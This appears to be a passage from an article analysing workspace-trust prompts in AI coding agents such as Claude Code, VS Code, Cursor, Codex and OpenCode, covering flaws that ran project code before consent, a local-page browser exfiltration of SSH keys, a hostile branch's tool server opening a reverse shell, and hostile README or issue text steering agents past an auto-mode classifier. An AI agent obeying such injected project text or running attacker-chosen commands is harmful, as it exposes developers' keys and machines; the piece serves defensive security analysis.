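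The prompt now covers much more. Microsoft's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, describes a Restricted Mode that disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, project settings, extensions and AI agents in folders that nobody has trusted. A new folder opens in this mode with a banner, and the old dialog no longer appears by default. The developer can trust the folder from the banner, or trust a parent folder, which also trusts every project inside it.

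Trusting a folder can also cover things the developer may not have thought about. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, that trust extends to the tool servers the project configures. These can then start without another prompt, so Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells developers to check the project's tasks, hooks and server commands first.

Claude Code shows its own trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they have not trusted before, and it normally remembers the answer. Some settings shared through the repository take effect only after this step, apparently including rules about which commands may run without approval. An automated job has nobody to answer the dialog, and Claude Code skips the trust check in non-interactive runs, according to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's security page.

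Users once had to approve most of the agent's commands even after trusting the folder. Anthropic says terminal and VS Code sessions now start by default in auto mode, which relies on a classifier to screen commands. Users still had to turn this mode on when the AI Now Institute's researchers bypassed it in July. If a user keeps the default, Claude Code may now run a command that the classifier accepts without asking anything after the trust prompt.

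### Code that ran before anyone agreed

Some products ran a project's code without first asking whether the user trusted it. In September 2025, the security company Oasis Security reported that Cursor, which is based on VS Code, came with the trust feature switched off. The Hacker News explained that a task set to start when the folder opened therefore ran immediately, even if the developer only wanted to look at the files. Users could turn the feature on if they knew it was off.

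Claude Code had the feature on, but it also had two easily confused flaws that let a project's code run too early. The better known is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of software flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes it to a bug in the trust dialog that let project code run before the user accepted. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) rates its severity 8.7 out of 10 and gives 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

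The other flaw worked through plugins for Yarn, a package manager for JavaScript, and affected only machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records that Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.39. In both cases, the victim only had to start Claude Code in a hostile folder. Liu and colleagues list related flaws in Codex and Cursor and say that such attacks often succeed before the developer sees a warning.

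These were real security flaws by Chen's test, because the victim had not yet agreed to run anything. The agent software created the flaws, and the model played no part in them.

Anthropic fixed both flaws. It has handled later reports on the same principle, treating code that runs before the user consents as a flaw and code that runs afterwards as normal product behavior. The 2026 disputes are about how much that consent covers.

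### The built-in browsers

Several coding tools include a browser so that the agent can preview web pages it is working on. In an ordinary browser, a page opened from the disk cannot read the user's other files. Forever Security found that such a page could read them in the browsers built into Codex, VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop.

In the company's demonstration, a project looked like a financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up by following the README. The assistant offered a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicked it. The page read files from all over the disk. It found them using the hidden index files that macOS writes into every folder a user has opened in Finder. On the researchers' machine, it collected and sent out data including SSH keys and npm tokens.

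To prevent this, Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted a local page to its project folder, but the restriction did not apply to a background script started by the page. Codex had no such restriction.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports, pointing to the trust prompt. Anthropic's position is hard to interpret because it declined Forever's report, filed on 23 July, but accepted one that Noma Security, another security company, filed the next day. Help Net Security does not describe Noma's report. If it concerned the same flaw, Anthropic must have decided that trusting a folder did not excuse the flaw. Noma may equally have found a different flaw, or shown more clearly what an attacker could do.

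OpenAI had not replied to Forever. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, but Help Net Security no longer counted Claude Desktop among the unpatched products.

The vendors' answer is partly persuasive here. The victim had trusted the project and asked an agent to set it up, so the attacker could have committed the same theft with a setup script or, in VS Code, with a tool server that starts as soon as the user trusts the folder. The browser flaw gave him a less conspicuous way to do it.

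But Anthropic and Microsoft had restricted local pages to the project folder, and that restriction would have no purpose in a trusted folder if trusting a project meant allowing its pages to read the whole disk. A developer who knows about the restriction could reasonably expect clicking on a report to be safer than running a script. The vendors can argue that the broken restriction is a minor bug, but the trust prompt doesn't justify leaving it broken.

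### A branch that did not exist yet

The vendors' reasoning is harder to defend in a case from August 2026, because the attacker is not the person whose project the developer trusted. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a hypothetical maintainer who trusts his own repository so that he can use Claude Code in it. Months later, a stranger opens a pull request that appears to fix a bug. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch and starts Claude Code to help him review it.

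The branch contains a settings file for tool servers. Claude Code starts a local tool server to find out which tools it offers, and starting the server means running whatever command the file specifies. In Immersive Labs' demonstration, the command opened a reverse shell to the attacker before the maintainer had typed a request. The attack worked even if the user was not logged in to Claude.

Anthropic replied that the product was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the user later checks out there, including other branches. It added that VS Code treats new content the same way and that the prompt is not meant to protect against malicious changes to a trusted repository.

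Immersive Labs reports that the command ran without further confirmation, but Anthropic's security page says that servers in this settings file have their own approval prompt, except in some kinds of session. The demonstration may have used one of those sessions, or Anthropic may have changed the product since. In its reply to Immersive Labs, Anthropic did not dispute that the command had run.

By Chen's test, the stranger gained a great deal. Previously, he could propose a change to the project but could not run anything on the maintainer's computer. The maintainer had only prepared to read the change. Running the branch's tests would have given the stranger the same power, but the maintainer had not chosen to run them.

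This is therefore an attack on an agent's user by someone who had no other way onto the machine, and again the attacker did not deceive a model. Anthropic is right that VS Code has the same rule, but the rule has worse consequences in a tool that people increasingly use to review strangers' code.

### OpenCode's tool servers

The makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, took a similar position about a different boundary. Pillar Security reported at the end of August 2026 that a hostile remote tool server could run commands on the Windows machine of a user who had connected to it over the internet.

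Such a server logs the user in by supplying the address of a web page for OpenCode to open. A library used by OpenCode passed this address to PowerShell without quoting it properly, so PowerShell ran part of it as a command. The Nx workflow had the same kind of flaw in its handling of pull-request titles, and correct quoting fixes both.

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, called malicious tool servers "outside their threat model". Anomaly nevertheless fixed the flaw in a version released on 28 September, according to Pillar Security. It published no advisory and obtained no CVE number, so companies' scanners for known flaws will not flag unsafe versions.

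Anomaly's position would be reasonable for a tool server that runs on the user's own machine, since that program can already do what the user can, but it is hard to defend for a remote server. People routinely connect to remote services without expecting them to gain a shell. If a browser ran commands from a web address, its maker would not blame the user for visiting the site.

The fix does not prove that Anomaly changed its mind, because companies often correct mistakes they don't regard as security flaws. But users would have benefited from hearing about the change, whether or not Anomaly called it a security fix.

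### The vendors' reasoning at its best

The vendors have a good general argument. A developer who trusts a hostile project is already exposed, because its build script, tests and tool servers can all read his keys. Closing one route to his files leaves the others open. Make will run a hostile Makefile without asking, and nobody reports this as a flaw in make. Chen's hatchway rule implies that it isn't a flaw in an agent either when the agent runs the hooks of a project its user has trusted.

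The moment a developer trusts a folder is also a sensible place for the boundary. Colleagues change a shared project every day. If each change cancelled that trust, the developer would have to approve the folder again after almost every update and would soon stop reading the prompt. Package managers and build tools don't ask again when a script changes, and developers have generally accepted this.

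A clear boundary also helps vendors decide what to fix first. The two flaws that ran code before the trust dialog endangered everyone who opened a stranger's folder, including people who would have declined to trust it. If a report starts with "the user trusts the malicious project," a fix would probably not protect that user.

### Whether a developer can say no

This reasoning depends on the developer having decided to trust the project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that developers make no such decision, because coding agents are unusable in an untrusted project and so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He concludes that the prompt does not protect users at all. Immersive Labs also complains that there is "no middle ground" between trusting the folder and doing without the tool.

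Weizman gives no figures for how often people decline the prompt, and "no protection" is too strong. Even if most people accept it, the prompt can protect the few who look first, because VS Code lets them read and edit files in Restricted Mode and stop there if they find something suspicious.

The complaint is more serious when a developer wants the agent to help decide whether a project is safe. Microsoft advises developers to keep a project in Restricted Mode until they have reviewed it for malicious content. But agents don't work in Restricted Mode, so a developer who wants an agent to do the review must trust the project first. Accepting the prompt is then evidence only that the developer wanted to use the product, yet vendors rely on it as if the developer had judged the project's authors to be honest.

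Vendors could build agents that work in folders the user hasn't trusted. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes one such coding agent, Bob. In an untrusted folder, Bob ignores the project's settings, does not connect to its tool servers, and asks the user before running any tool, even one the user has approved in general. The repeated prompts would be tiresome in daily work but are bearable for a single review. Other makers designed their agents to be unusable without trust, so it is harder for them to treat the user's click as a free choice.

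### Consent to code and consent to text

Trusting a folder combines two permissions that a developer might want to give separately. One allows the project's code to run. The other allows text to influence what an agent does. The difference shows in who chooses the command:

| What happens after the user trusts the folder | Who chooses the command | What the user must have accepted |
|---|---|---|
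| A hook runs or a tool server starts | The author of the project's settings | The project's code |
| The agent follows the project's instruction file | The model, guided by the project's author | The project's text |
| The agent follows a comment on an issue | The model, guided by a stranger | Text from people outside the project |

The comparison with a build tool works well for the hooks and servers in the first row. The author wrote the command, the developer agreed to run the author's code, and a careful person could have read the command first. The comparison also works for the second row if the developer was going to build the project anyway.

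It does not work for the third row. A developer may have good reason to trust a project's authors, but strangers write comments on its issues, and those comments are not in the folder he trusted. Files in a trusted folder can also come from outsiders, as when a website saved an instruction file to Downloads.

Microsoft accepts this distinction in its guidance, describing retrieved content as "not automatically a trustworthy instruction", even if it comes from a service the user authorised. It also says that trust permits access or execution but does not certify that the results are safe. Yet when a user trusts a project, the same decision allows its tasks to run and switches on the agent that will read such content.

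A developer may also want the two permissions reversed. The reviewer in Friendly Fire wanted an agent to read a stranger's files but might not have wanted the stranger's program to run. With a single trust prompt, he can't allow the first and refuse the second.

Claude Code does have a partial separation at a later stage. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the program enforces the permission rules, and that text in CLAUDE.md can shape what the model attempts but cannot change those rules. A README therefore cannot override a user's rule forbidding a command. This protects users who write strict rules or carefully approve each command. In auto mode, however, hostile text may get past both the model and the classifier, as Friendly Fire's README did.

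### What users learn from the prompt

The wording of these prompts still reflects their origin. Eclipse Theia's *Workspace Trust in the Theia IDE* describes a dialog, modelled on VS Code's, where users choose whether to trust whoever wrote the files in a folder and are told that code in the folder may run if they agree. This is a fair description of the first permission, but a user could read it carefully and still not realise that an agent might take instructions from the project's documentation, let alone from a stranger's comment.

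Some newer prompts give the user more information. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI scans the folder before the user decides whether to trust it, and lists any custom commands, tool servers, hooks, skills and changed settings. A user who saw an unexpected hook in this list would have a concrete reason to decline. The list would help less against Friendly Fire, because its hostile advice was in a README.

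OpenAI's Codex shows a second prompt about hooks after the user has trusted the folder. Datadog Security Labs found two gaps in this review. The user reviews the hook's definition but not the contents of any script it refers to, so a harmless-looking definition can run a harmful script. Local tool servers don't get this review, and they start before the user has typed anything.

Immersive Labs proposes a remedy for its own case. When the user trusts a folder, the agent program would record a fingerprint of every settings file that can run code. If one later changed, the program would name the file and prompt the user again. The maintainer would then learn, before any tool server started, that the stranger's branch had altered the list of servers. Immersive Labs admits that some users would click through this warning too. But most changes to a project don't touch these files, so the warning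 would appear much less often than a prompt after every update, which answers the vendors' best objection to asking twice.

Fingerprints work for hooks and servers because the program can list in advance which files can run commands. It can't do this for text, because an agent may take instructions from an issue that somebody writes next month, and no prompt at the start of a session can show the developer that issue. The developer can only decide beforehand what the agent may do after reading it, which requires permission rules and a sandbox rather than a trust prompt.
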